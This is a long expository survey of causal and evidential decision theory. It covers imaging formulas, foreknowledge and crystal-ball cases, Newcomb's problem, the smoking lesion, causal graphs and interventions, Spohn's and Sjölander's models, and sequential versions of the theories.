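This formula requires that the conditional chances exist in every world to which the agent gives positive credence, but she needn't give the act itself any credence. The student can be certain that she will study and still have a view about her chances of passing if she didn't study. Rabinowicz adds that these chances may exist even in a world where the agent can't perform the act.

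### Imaging

Lewis's and Sobel's formulas are both instances of a more general formula. An imaging function I takes a world v and an act A, and returns a probability distribution I_{v,A} over worlds where the agent does A. To image her credences on A, the agent redistributes her credence in each world v according to I_{v,A}.

Newcomb's problem shows how this differs from conditioning. With even prior odds and 99% accuracy, the agent's credences are as follows.

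| | Full box | Empty box |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| She takes both | 0.005 | 0.495 |

To condition on one-boxing, she discards the bottom row and scales up the top row, which raises her credence in a full box to 0.99. To image on one-boxing, she adds each number in the bottom row to the number above it, because her choice wouldn't change the contents of the box. Her credence in a full box stays at 0.5.

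Rabinowicz writes the general schema as

U(A) = Σ_v C(v) Σ_w I_{v,A}(w) · V(w).

In Sobel's formula, I is the tendency function T. In Lewis's, I_{v,A}(w) is C(w | AK_v), the agent's credence in w given that she does A and that the dependency hypothesis true in v holds. Gallow treats the three formulas as successive generalisations, with Gibbard and Harper's covering the case in which each act would have a definite outcome.

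Lewis's and Sobel's formulas agree if

T_{v,A}(w) = C(w | AS_v),

where S_v says that the conditional chances are those that obtain in v. In other words, once the agent supposes what the chances are and that she does A, her credences about the results must match those chances. Strictly, S_v is more specific than K_v, because it also covers chances of things she doesn't care about. Rabinowicz first raised this as an objection to Lewis, but accepted Lewis's reply that the extra detail makes no difference to the value of any act.

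### A gamble with a hunch

Rabinowicz describes a kind of case where this assumption fails. Suppose a gamble costs 60 and pays either 100 or nothing. Taking it starts a chance process, which the agent knows has a 1/2 chance of paying. But because of a hunch, her credence that the gamble will pay if she takes it is 0.9. Declining is worth 0.

There is only one dependency hypothesis to consider, on which taking the gamble gives a 1/2 chance of winning. Lewis's formula uses the agent's credence given this hypothesis and the act, which is 0.9:

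0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (−60) = +30.

Sobel's formula uses the chance:

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−60) = −10.

Gibbard and Harper's formula uses her credence that the gamble would pay if she took it. If there is a fact about whether it would pay, and her credence that it would is 0.9, the result is again +30. If there is no such fact, the formula fails as it did for the coin bet.

Although the +30 is defined, Lewis did not defend it. Rabinowicz originally took such cases to show that Lewis and Sobel give conflicting advice. Lewis corrected him in a 1982 letter, explaining that his own theory was not meant to guide agents who think they have foreknowledge of chance events. Lewis had already written in his 1981 paper that he had no firm views about these cases and thought them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

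Lewis didn't dismiss such agents as irrational. He wanted his theory to apply to imperfectly rational agents as far as possible. He also thought time travel and precognition were logically possible, and that a perfectly rational agent might have good evidence of them. But he didn't know what such an agent should do.

Lewis gave the example of someone about to go into battle. Buying armour would greatly improve her chances of surviving, but would leave her a pauper. Trustworthy news from the future says that she will survive, but not whether she bought the armour. Lewis saw excellent reasons both for and against buying it.

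In his reply, Rabinowicz valued survival at 100 and poverty at −10, and set the chance of survival at 2/3 with armour and 1/3 without. In the table, c is the agent's credence, after hearing the news, that she will buy the armour.

| | Buy the armour | Don't buy it |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 90 | 100 |
| Lewis's formula | 90 | 100 |
| Sobel's formula, ordinary chances | 56.7 | 33.3 |
| Sobel's formula, centred chances | 56.7 + 33.3c | 100 − 66.7c |

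The first two rows take her survival for granted whichever act they evaluate. The third ignores the news.

### Centred chances

Rabinowicz prefers the last row. An ordinary chance depends only on what has happened up to the time of the choice, whereas a centred chance also depends on what happens later. In a world where the agent does A, the centred chance of an outcome given A is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. In a world where she doesn't do A, the centred chance is the ordinary chance of the outcome given both A and everything that happens in that world independently of A.

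One of his examples involves a bet that two coins will match. The first coin has a 1/2 chance of heads and is tossed whether or not the agent bets. The second has a 1/3 chance of heads and is tossed only if she bets. Before the first toss, her chance of winning if she bets is 1/2. Suppose she declines, and the first coin lands heads. She would then have won only if the second had also landed heads, so the centred chance of winning is 1/3.

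In the worlds where the soldier buys armour, she survives, so buying is worth 90 there. In the worlds where she doesn't buy it, the news was that she would survive without it. If she had bought it, her chance of survival would have been 2/3, so buying is worth 56.7 there. Averaging the two gives the entry in the table, and buying is better if c exceeds 13/30. By the same method, the gamble is worth 30c − 10(1 − c) = 40c − 10, where c is now the agent's credence that she will take it, so she should take it if c exceeds 1/4.

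Sobel's formula with ordinary chances doesn't depend on the agent's credences in her own acts in this way. Rabinowicz grants that the dependence is strange, but he thinks the cases are strange too. He argues for centring on the grounds that an act's actual utility should take account of what actually happens. Someone who accepts a favourable bet and loses has done worse than she would have by declining. Expected utility should then be the agent's expectation of this actual utility.

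The argument implies that whether an act is the better one can depend on whether the agent performs it. Suppose a bet costs 1 and pays 5 if a fair coin lands heads, and nobody will toss the coin unless the agent bets. If she bets and loses, the utility of betting is −1. If she declines, the utility of betting is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Rabinowicz finds this dependence worrying, though he notes that expected utility varies only with what she believes she will do.

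He also lacks a fully satisfactory definition of centred chance. He proposes that it is the limit of the ordinary chance as time goes on. But suppose that every toss in an infinite series of fair tosses lands tails, which is possible. The ordinary chance of at least one head is always 1, so its limit is 1, but the centred chance should be 0.

Lewis couldn't simply substitute centred chances into his formula. If the agent does A in a world u with the same tendencies as v, centring gives u a chance of 1 at u, given A. Since v has the same tendencies, u also has a chance of 1 at v, given A, so no chance can lie between 0 and 1. Lewis therefore used uncentred chances, but still held that a coin that will land heads would land heads if tossed.

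### Revising chance or causation

One could also deny that the troublesome cases are possible. Spencer (2018) discusses "crystal balls", meaning anything in the present that carries news of the still undetermined future, such as magical tea leaves or a time traveller's brain. According to Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Spencer denies that certain kinds of foreknowledge are possible to rescue CDT. On this view, if an oracle knows that a coin will land tails, the chance of tails is already above 1/2. Someone with genuine news that the gamble will probably pay would then be wrong to think its chance of paying is 1/2. If the chance is 0.9, Sobel's formula also gives +30.

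This reply doesn't cover agents who merely believe they have foreknowledge. Gallow points out that even if foreknowledge is impossible, it might be rational to take seriously the possibility of having it. An agent might have a hunch that makes her 0.9 confident of an outcome, while firmly believing that its chance is 1/2. She still has to choose, and Lewis wanted decision theory to advise people with unfounded beliefs where it could.

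Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, thinks such cases expose a conflict within Lewis's views. He imagines a free bet on a fair coin that pays $100 for a correct bet on heads and $50 for a correct bet on tails. A reliable informant with a crystal ball says that when the agent bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. The expected values of betting on heads and tails are $50 and $25 if the agent uses the coin's chances, but $1 and $49.50 if the agent uses the informant's figure.

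Lewis held that news of this kind overrides known chances when an agent forms her credences, which favours betting on tails. But if the agent may also decline to bet, the news is only about what happens if she bets, and CDT is supposed to ignore what an act merely indicates. The news can still enter Lewis's formula, because V(AK) contains credences conditional on the act, but Price thinks this readmits the evidence that Lewis meant to exclude. It would also be odd for the advice to depend on whether she may decline, since nobody has reason to decline a free bet. Price says that if Lewis sets such cases aside, he abandons the dispute with EDT exactly where it matters.

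Price's remedy borrows from Ned Hall, who treats chance as an expert on what to believe given one's evidence. Price extends this idea to causation. In his view, an outcome depends causally on an act if and only if an expert agent, deciding whether to perform the act, would treat the act as evidence about the outcome. On this view, the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem depend causally on the choice, so CDT recommends taking one box.

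Price's definition of causation seems to imply that people can protect themselves from a smoking gene by not smoking. Price denies this by appealing to the tickle defence. If the choice gives the agent no further evidence about the gene, there is no causal dependence either. Causal theorists may object that Price has merely changed the meaning of "cause". He replies that anyone who prefers another meaning may use it but should still choose according to the evidence. The dispute is then about whether evidence of this kind should guide action, which his definition can't settle.

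### Changing the order of supposing and learning

Christopher Hitchcock and Reuben Stern instead amend the rule for using evidence. They state their proposals in terms of interventions on causal graphs, but Gallow restates them using imaging. In ordinary CDT, the agent first conditions her credences on all her evidence and then images on an act. Hitchcock reverses the two steps. The order matters only if the evidence concerns something the act can influence.

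Gallow gives an example with two Christmas presents, one for the agent and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent must put a decorative sticker on one of them, and she initially considers all four combinations of toy and sticker placement equally likely. An oracle then tells her that the present she chooses will contain the toy.

With ordinary CDT, she first learns that the present with the sticker contains the toy. She then has equal credence in two possibilities: that she has the toy and will put the sticker on her own present, and that her sister has the toy and will get the sticker. Moving the sticker wouldn't move the toy, so her credence that she has it stays at 1/2 whichever act she supposes. With Hitchcock's rule, she first supposes that the sticker is on her own present, which leaves the toy equally likely to be in either present, and then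 learns that the present with the sticker contains it. She is now certain that she has the toy. If she instead supposes that the sticker is on her sister's present, she becomes certain that she has the coal.

Gallow sides with ordinary CDT. Suppose the agent values the toy at $100 and must pay $90 to put the sticker on her own present. An onlooker who can see inside both presents will think she is wasting her money, whichever one contains the toy. This argument closely resembles the one about the friend who can see into Newcomb's box. Someone who accepts that argument should accept this one too, but it gives a defender of EDT no new reason to be convinced.

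Stern's rule is to condition on ordinary evidence and then suppose the act together with the foreknown fact. In his example, the agent would enjoy smoking, which causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs. An oracle reports that a future test will find her lungs blackened. Stern holds the blackening fixed when supposing each act, so smoking adds no risk and she may as well smoke. Gallow adds the assumption that she is very confident nothing else blackens lungs. In that case, if she smokes, her choice probably gives her cancer, and if she finds herself refraining, she should begin to doubt the oracle.

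Gallow also offers a simpler counterexample to Stern's rule. An agent can take $1 or $100, and an oracle tells her that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If she holds the oracle's prediction fixed while supposing that she takes the $1, the two options have the same value, and Stern's rule would permit her to take the $1.

### Gallow's version of causal decision theory

Gallow argues that foreknowledge raises no new problem for CDT if the imaging function satisfies two conditions. The first, centring, is that supposing an act changes nothing in a world where the agent performs it. The second, causal independence, is that supposing an act never changes a fact that the act doesn't influence.

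The second condition matters when a bet has no effect on the event it concerns. Suppose a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. The coin will be tossed whether or not the agent bets, and an oracle tells her it will land tails. With ordinary chances, the bet is worth +$25 despite the news. With centring alone, it is worth 25 − 75c dollars, where c is her credence that she will bet, so she should bet if c is below 1/3. Both results are absurd, since she knows the bet would lose. Causal independence requires her to hold the toss result fixed, which makes the bet worth −$50.

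The two conditions also clarify the gamble with the hunch. If the draw would take place anyway, and the agent is 90% confident of a winning result whatever she does, the gamble is worth +30. If taking the gamble starts the draw, there may be no result to hold fixed in the worlds where she declines. The gamble is then worth 40c − 10, as with centred chances. A description of the problem therefore needs to include whether the draw would take place anyway, as well as the known chance of 1/2 and the hunch of 0.9.

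When the act does affect the chance event, Gallow accepts that the answer depends on what the agent expects to do. In one example, she must flip either a black coin, with a 2/3 chance of heads, or a white coin, with a 2/3 chance of tails. If she flips the black coin, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails, while the white coin carries no bet. An oracle says the coin she flips will land tails. Flipping the black coin is worth 30 − 120c, where c is her credence that she will flip it, so it is better than flipping the white coin only if c is below 1/4.

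Gallow argues that knowing the result will be tails doesn't settle that she should flip the white coin, because she doesn't know it will be tails whichever coin she flips. Whichever she chooses, the other choice would have been better. If she flips the white coin, the oracle's news was about that coin, and she has passed up a bet worth $30. If she flips the black coin, she loses $90 that she could have kept.

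Gallow thinks CDT is right about what each choice would achieve, but still sees a fault in how CDT's advice changes with the agent's predictions. The same fault occurs without foreknowledge, when an agent faces a reliable predictor who wants to thwart her. Gallow's defence therefore shows only that foreknowledge adds no new difficulty. The defence also depends on the two conditions. Adam Bales has shown that different imaging functions can support either decision about the armour. Gallow replies that each function Bales uses to get a decisive answer violates one of the conditions, and so leads to bad advice in one of the coin cases.

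### News from time travellers

Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, discuss a case by Nikk Effingham in which an agent seems able to do something useful in response to news from the future. Effingham's future self arrives, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can change the past or the future. But somebody could use torture or hypnosis to convince Effingham that a war had happened, poison him with polonium and send him back in time. The report would then be false, and everyone else could live. Effingham thinks these measures would be rational.

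Effingham and Price draw different conclusions from such cases. Effingham thinks that CDT and EDT give the same advice in time travel cases, so a causal theorist can follow that advice for causal reasons. Price thinks that foreknowledge shows CDT itself needs revision. Bourne and Caddick Bourne point out that both rely on the claim that what causally depends on an act is sensitive to what we have reason to believe will happen.

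A causal theorist can reject that claim. If the deception does not influence whether a war breaks out, then supposing the deception leaves the probability of war unchanged, and the poisoning only adds a victim. Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue that one can coherently keep both the causal standard of rationality and its usual advice in these cases, though they don't claim that CDT is correct. In their view, an agent who misses out on something by following her own standard may look absurd without being irrational.

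## Causal graphs and the choice of variables

Lewis's and Sobel's formulas assume that the agent has views about what her act would bring about, but they don't specify how to write those views down. Statisticians and computer scientists use causal graphs for this purpose. A causal graph consists of variables and arrows. Each arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly influences, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Multiplying these distributions gives the probability of any combination of values.

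### Conditioning and intervening

Everitt and colleagues use a small graph with a hidden state s, an act a and an outcome e. The hidden state influences both the act and the outcome, and the act influences the outcome, so

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a).

An intervention, written do(a), sets the act from outside. The act then no longer depends on the hidden state, so the modeller deletes the factor P(a | s) and keeps the others:

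P(s, e | do(a)) = P(s) · P(e | s, a).

An agent who conditions on the act keeps the deleted factor and divides by P(a). By Bayes' rule, P(s) · P(a | s) / P(a) is P(s | a). Summing over the hidden states gives the probabilities that the two theories attach to an outcome:

EDT: P(e | a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(s) · P(e | s, a).

The formulas differ only in how they weight the hidden states. In the kitten problem, the deleted factor is the probability that a person pets the kitten, given whether they are infected. Without it, the credence in infection stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.8. If infected and healthy people were equally likely to pet the kitten, the theories would agree.

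The graph also helps answer a complaint about Newcomb's problem. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* presented the story as a choice between two incompatible versions, one in which the prediction depends probabilistically on the choice and one in which it doesn't. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, replies that the second version discards the predictor's skill, which is the point of the story, and that a prediction can depend on the choice probabilistically but not causally. In the graph, a single probability distribution has both features, because P(s | a) differs from P(s) while P(s | do(a)) equals P(s).

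But the probabilities don't determine the arrows. Suppose kittens transmit the parasite, so the arrow runs from petting to infection. The same probabilities then factor as P(a) · P(s | a) · P(e | s, a). Intervening on petting deletes only the factor P(a), so the credence in infection given petting is 0.8. CDT therefore also advises leaving the kitten alone.

### The data each theory needs

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes how an agent could estimate the probabilities in each formula. For EDT, it is enough to watch similar agents facing the same problem and record what they observe, what they do and how well they fare. For CDT, an experimenter has to assign acts to similar agents at random. The experimenter must also be outside the system, so that a predictor can't foresee the assignments.

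In Newcomb's problem, suppose half of all agents are inclined to take one box and half to take both, and the predictor reads these inclinations with 99% accuracy. If everyone follows their inclination, one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and two-boxers with $11,000. Suppose instead that an experimenter secretly tosses a coin for each agent and makes them take one box or two accordingly. The predictor still reads only inclinations, so about half the agents in each group find a full box, and the averages are about $500,000 and $501,000. But if the predictor could foresee the coin tosses as reliably as it reads inclinations, the experiment would give the same averages as observation, $990,000 and $11,000.

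An agent who relies on observation still has to decide who counts as similar to her. Someone who notices an urge to pet the kitten should compare herself with others who have noticed the same urge. The tickle defence amounts to the prediction that, within this group, those who pet the kitten are infected no more often than those who don't.

CDT doesn't always require experiments. Its formula contains only P(s) and P(e | s, a), so a researcher who can test people for the parasite can estimate both by observation. But she must already know that the graph is correct, and in particular that petting doesn't cause infection.

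### Merging the hidden states

A modeller can represent uncertainty about the outcome in two ways. She can put it in the hidden state, or she can treat it as chance, so that the same act in the same state may lead to different outcomes. Everitt and colleagues point out that she can always move all of it into chance. She replaces the hidden states with a single state that has probability 1, and defines new probabilities for the acts and outcomes:

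P′(a) = Σ P(s) · P(a | s)

P′(e | a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(e | s, a).

These are the probabilities that acts and outcomes had in the original model. In Newcomb's problem, the agent still takes one box with probability 0.5. If she does, she gets $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and nothing with probability 0.01. If she takes both, she gets $1,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,001,000 with probability 0.01. Someone who sees only the agents' choices and winnings can't tell the two models apart.

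CDT recommends a different act in the new model. With only one hidden state, the act can't be evidence about which state obtains, so conditioning and intervening give the same result.

| | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, in either model | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT, with "full" and "empty" as hidden states | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| CDT, with one merged state | $990,000 | $11,000 |

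Merging the states also reverses CDT's advice about the kitten. Everitt and colleagues don't find it surprising that the advice depends on how the states are modelled, given the special place of the hidden state in the graph. They conclude that the modeller must decide which uncertainty to put in the hidden state and which to attribute to chance. They regard a general principle for deciding this as an open question.

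There is at least a partial principle for choosing variables. The merged model fits everything an onlooker could observe, but it wrongly predicts that people whom the experimenter in the secret experiment makes take one box will average $990,000. In the story they average $500,000. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* requires a graph to include every common cause of any two of its variables, and the merged model omits the common cause of the act and the payoff. Lewis's definition of a dependency hypothesis also excludes the merged model, because a complete statement of what depends causally on the act would include the fact that the contents of the box don't.

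The principle leaves the modeller some freedom. She could use the agent's inclination as the hidden state instead of the contents of the box, and treat the predictor's errors as chance. Half the agents are inclined each way, so an intervention leaves the box full with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, and CDT gives the same values as before. But she has to know the causal facts to apply the principle. If she has only watched other agents, she can't tell from the frequencies whether she has omitted a common cause. To find out by experiment, she would have to outwit the predictor.

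*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), which Everitt and colleagues cite on the open question, describes a similar difficulty in representing the act. CDT needs a graph in which the act is a single variable. A computer's act arises from the behaviour of many transistors, and it may be hard to say which part of the world is the act, especially if the program runs on several machines. A model that ignores the transistors may also leave out something important. If some choices require so much computation that the machine might overheat, the outcome depends on how the agent reaches its choice as well as on what it chooses. Soares and Fallenstein find it plausible that a graph could represent such cases, but not obvious how.

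### Is a choice an intervention?

In the secret experiment, somebody other than the agent sets the act. This leaves open whether an agent intervenes when she makes her own choice. Glymour and Meek argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT depends on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings it about. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* extends their proposal to further problems. On this view, both schools can use Jeffrey's formula and disagree only about what to put into it.

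Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that an agent may have no intervention available. In the technical sense, an intervention is an influence on the act that is independent of the act's other causes in the graph. Suppose an agent's disposition completely determines her choice, and the predictor makes mistakes only because it can't observe her disposition perfectly. Nothing else influences her act, so no intervention is available, yet she still has to choose. Schwarz adds that robots face decisions too, though almost nobody thinks they have a will that escapes causation.

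Suppose that random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles sometimes make her take one box. These fluctuations count as interventions in the technical sense, but she doesn't control them, so it would be odd for her to evaluate one-boxing by supposing that one of them occurs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a related problem for EDT. A machine will almost certainly take a poor option, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disrupt it. If it learned that it had taken the best option, it would infer that it was damaged and pay a large sum to be reset. Conditioning on the best option can therefore make it look worse than the poor one.

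Schwarz also develops an objection by Reuben Stern. An agent may be certain that an intervention has no bearing on an outcome and yet treat it as evidence about the outcome, because she is unsure of the chances. Imagine that two coins came from the same factory, which gives all its coins either a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of heads. The tosses don't influence each other, but seeing one coin land heads is evidence that the other will too. Schwarz applies these numbers to an intervention and a desirable outcome. Each has a chance of 0.9 on one hypothesis and 0.1 on the other, and the agent considers the hypotheses equally likely. Supposing that the intervention occurs raises her credence in the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, and her credence in the outcome from 0.5 to

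0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If she puts these credences into Jeffrey's formula, she will choose an act because it is good news, which is what CDT was supposed to prevent. To avoid this, Stern follows Lewis and weights each causal hypothesis by the agent's unconditional credence in it. The two hypotheses then keep their weights of 0.5 whatever act she supposes, and the probability of the outcome also stays at 0.5.

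Schwarz at first thought that this remedy made interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the agent could consider two causal models, one in which the box is certainly full and one in which it is certainly empty. Her act can't change a certainty, so ordinary conditioning within each model leads her to take both boxes. Schwarz withdraws this suggestion in *IDT again*, after a conversation with Stern. Causal modellers usually require every arrow in a graph to be needed to account for the probabilities. If the box is certainly full whatever the prediction, the arrow from the prediction to the contents isn't needed. An orthodox modeller who knows the predictor's success rate therefore seems to have only one causal model to consider, and conditioning within that model favours taking one box. The agent also can't treat her decision as an independent influence on her act, because she is confident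 that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides. The merged state raised much the same problem. Lewis can include the contents of the box in a dependency hypothesis, but the usual rules for causal graphs make it hard to treat the contents that way.

### Spohn's graph

In Everitt and colleagues' graph, the contents of the box influence the agent's choice, although she can't see them. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives a more realistic version, in which the agent's predisposition influences both the prediction and her act. Intervening on the act still doesn't change the prediction, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

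In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that a causal theorist should take one box. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, along with the standard reply that the problem rewards irrationality, but he came to find that reply self-pitying. His new argument separates what the agent does in front of the boxes (the act) from the state of mind that causes her to do it (the decision), which consists of beliefs, desires and an intention. Spohn draws arrows from the decision to both the act and the prediction.

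If the agent chooses between decisions, she can influence the contents of the box by ordinary causation. If the predictor detects her decision with 99% accuracy, deciding to take one box is worth $990,000 and deciding to take both is worth $11,000. Spohn considers his conclusion a result of CDT because it requires neither backward causation nor an appeal to mere evidence.

The philosopher Ellery Eells had drawn a similar graph but reached the opposite conclusion. In his graph, some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the decision. According to the tickle defence, an agent who knows her own state of mind should then take both boxes. Spohn illustrates the difference by changing the smoking lesion story so that the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. A rational person would then avoid having the desire, and so wouldn't smoke.

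Most decision models contain the act but leave out the decision. When Spohn removes the decision from his graph, he has to preserve the link between its two effects. He usually draws an arrow from the earlier effect to the later one, which here would run from the prediction to the act. But Spohn's agent treats her present act as having no causes in the model, so she would delete this arrow and lose the link. He therefore draws the arrow from the act to the prediction, arguing that the timing of the prediction makes no difference to the causal structure. This arrow represents the common cause he removed, not an influence of the act on the past. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* includes a graph with the same arrow but treats it as a mere association, from which an agent can infer what to expect on learning of her act but not what would happen if she intervened.

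Spohn thinks his approach works best for Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and she gets the money even if she doesn't drink. By noon she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she can't sincerely intend to. Spohn replies that the scientist has asked for a decision before midnight. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness. She should therefore make the decision, refuse to reconsider it, and drink.

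In Newcomb's problem, nobody asks the agent to decide before the prediction, and she may first hear of the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this when she deliberates. He suggests that commitments can be like the many beliefs people hold without ever having thought about them, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

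Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. His statement of the problem gives the agent ample time to think after the boxes have been filled, because any earlier deliberation might influence the prediction. If she can still change her mind at that point, her final decision comes too late to influence the prediction, and the arrow that Spohn needs is missing. Spohn's graph shows that a causal theorist has reason to commit to one-boxing before the prediction, but it gives no such reason to someone who reaches the boxes undecided. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to the graph, which it presents as closer to Nozick's story.

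### Imposing a theory on a population

Arvid Sjölander, the author of *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, thinks that debates of this kind drag on partly because decision theorists rarely define what it means for a theory to do well. He proposes a definition using structural equations, which state how each variable in a graph results from its causes. For the smoking lesion they are

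G := f_G(ε_G)

A := f_A(G, ε_A)

Y := f_Y(G, A, ε_Y)

U := f_U(A, Y, ε_U),

where G is the lesion, A is smoking, Y is cancer and U is utility. Each ε is an error term, which stands for all the influences on a variable that the graph doesn't show. An agent is one complete set of values for the error terms, since these settle everything about her, and a population is a probability distribution over such sets. To intervene on smoking, one deletes the equation for A and puts the chosen value into the others.

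Sjölander also separates what agents believe from what is true. He adds a variable M for the agent's subjective model of the population and a variable D for the decision theory she follows. An EDT agent uses her model to pick the act with the highest E(U | A = a), the average utility of people who do a. A CDT agent picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), the average utility if everyone did a, where U(a) is the utility an agent would have if an intervention made her do a. Under Sjölander's own proposal, personal decision theory (PDT), each agent should pick the act she expects to be best for herself in particular.

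To compare theories, Sjölander takes the position of a policy-maker who could make everyone follow the same one, perhaps through education. He measures a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility if everyone followed d. He proves that CDT does at least as well as any theory that makes everyone act alike, including EDT, and that PDT does at least as well as any theory at all. Both results assume that agents' models are correct about the quantities their theory uses, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends.

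The kitten version of the smoking lesion shows how EDT can do badly even when its followers have true beliefs. In the existing population, people who leave the kitten alone have an average utility of −2, because only 20% of them are infected. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would pet the kitten, but half the population would still be infected, so the average would be −5. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would pet it, and the average would be −4. The average of −2 holds only while some people follow neither theory, because the parasite has no influence on an act that the agent's theory and beliefs fully determine.

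PDT improves on CDT when the same act affects people differently. Suppose 70% of people would get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from not smoking, and the rest would get the opposite. Everyone smokes under CDT, for an average utility of 0.7, while under PDT each person does what suits them, which raises the average to 1. But the assumption of correct models is much more demanding for PDT, because each agent must know exactly what utility she would get from each act. CDT agents need to know only the population averages. PDT's optimality then amounts to little more than the fact that people who know the result of every option can't do better than choose the best one. A follower of Lewis's CDT, who uses all her own credences, would choose the same acts if she had the same knowledge. Sjölander himself suspects that some authors already understand CDT in this personal way.

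In Newcomb's problem, the optimality result no longer applies. Sjölander includes an arrow from the agent's theory to the prediction, because a predictor might detect signs of the theory in her eye movements or neural activity. The theory then affects her utility through the contents of the box as well as through her act. CDT and PDT both recommend two-boxing, while EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough. Assuming that theories which recommend the same act to everyone also lead to the same predictions, CDT outperforms EDT if

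Δ < x/z,

where x is the thousand, z is the million, and Δ is how much more likely the predictor is to foresee two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. If the predictor is 99% accurate under either policy, Δ is 0.98, and EDT wins by $990,000 to $11,000. If the policy has no effect on the prediction, and the box is full half the time, CDT wins by $501,000 to $500,000.

For an EDT agent, Sjölander compares the same ratio, 0.001, with a correlation. The agent takes one box if the predictor foresees two-boxing more often for two-boxers than for one-boxers by a margin of more than 0.001. Whether a policy-maker should want the agent to reason this way depends on whether changing people's decision theories would change the predictions by as much. A predictor that relied on age, sex and education might be quite accurate today, but its predictions might not change if everyone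 switched to EDT.

The best policy might even be to randomise. Suppose that when everyone takes both boxes with probability p, the predictor predicts two-boxing with probability p². The average payoff is then 1,000p + 1,000,000(1 − p²) dollars, which is highest when p is 0.0005, where it is 25 cents more than the payoff from always taking one box.

Sjölander grants that the right measure of performance depends on one's perspective. His policy-maker acts before the prediction, like an agent in Spohn's graph who commits early. An agent already facing the boxes can no longer change which theory the predictor detected. A causal theorist could therefore advise a government to teach one-boxing and still take both boxes herself.

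## From one decision to a sequence

An agent that makes several choices over time may make some of them before a prediction and others after it. Everitt and colleagues find two natural ways to extend EDT to such an agent, but only one for CDT.

### Three value functions

At each step, the agent performs an act and receives a percept, which is whatever it observes next, including any payoff. A hidden state, fixed from the start, may influence every act and every percept. The history h is the record of acts and percepts so far, and a policy π assigns an act to every possible history. The value of following π from h onwards is

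V(h) = Σ Q(e) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

where a is the act that π assigns to h, and the sum runs over the possible next percepts e. Each percept contributes its own utility plus the value of continuing with π afterwards, weighted by its probability Q(e). The three theories use different probabilities:

Action-evidential: Q(e) = P(e | h, a)

Policy-evidential: Q(e) = P(e | h, a, π)

Causal: Q(e) = P(e | h, do(a))

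An action-evidential agent conditions on its next act. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on all its later acts agreeing with π. The two evidential formulas are the same if only one decision remains. A causal agent intervenes on its next act, so its credence in each hidden state stays at P(s | h).

All three agents treat their past acts as evidence. A causal agent that has petted a kitten becomes more confident that it has the parasite, although it ignored this connection when it decided to pet.

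These values are well defined only under certain assumptions. The agent has a fixed, finite lifetime, and utility after it isn't counted, so its utilities can't add up to infinity. The finite lifetime also lets a policy-evidential agent condition on its whole future, since an infinite sequence of prescribed acts would typically have probability zero. Every act must have positive probability in every hidden state, after any history that is possible in that state. Policies are deterministic, and the agent starts with an accurate model of its environment.

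The last three assumptions partly conflict. An agent with a deterministic policy will never perform acts its policy rules out, yet its model must give them positive probability. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch. They require the model to be accurate only in the ways relevant to the agent, because they want to study problems that come from planning rather than poor modelling.

They also require time consistency. A time-inconsistent agent plans to do one thing but prefers another when the moment comes, even though everything has gone as it expected. This can happen to an agent that always looks exactly ten steps ahead, because at each step it considers a payoff it had previously ignored. A fixed lifetime removes that cause. The policy must also prescribe, after every possible history, the act with the highest value at that point. Such a policy can be found by working backwards from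 the last step, and an agent that follows it never relies on a future act that it will refuse to carry out.

### The kitten and the doctor

In the sequential toxoplasmosis problem, the agent is again equally likely to be infected or healthy. It can first see a doctor, which subtracts 4 from its utility and cures any infection. If it doesn't, an infected agent falls ill at once with probability 0.8, and otherwise meets a kitten and falls ill afterwards. A healthy agent always meets a kitten. As before, illness subtracts 10, petting the kitten adds 1, and infected and healthy agents pet it with probability 0.8 and 0.2 respectively.

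Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone, because petting it would be bad news. Each therefore compares seeing the doctor, which is worth −4, with skipping the doctor and not petting.

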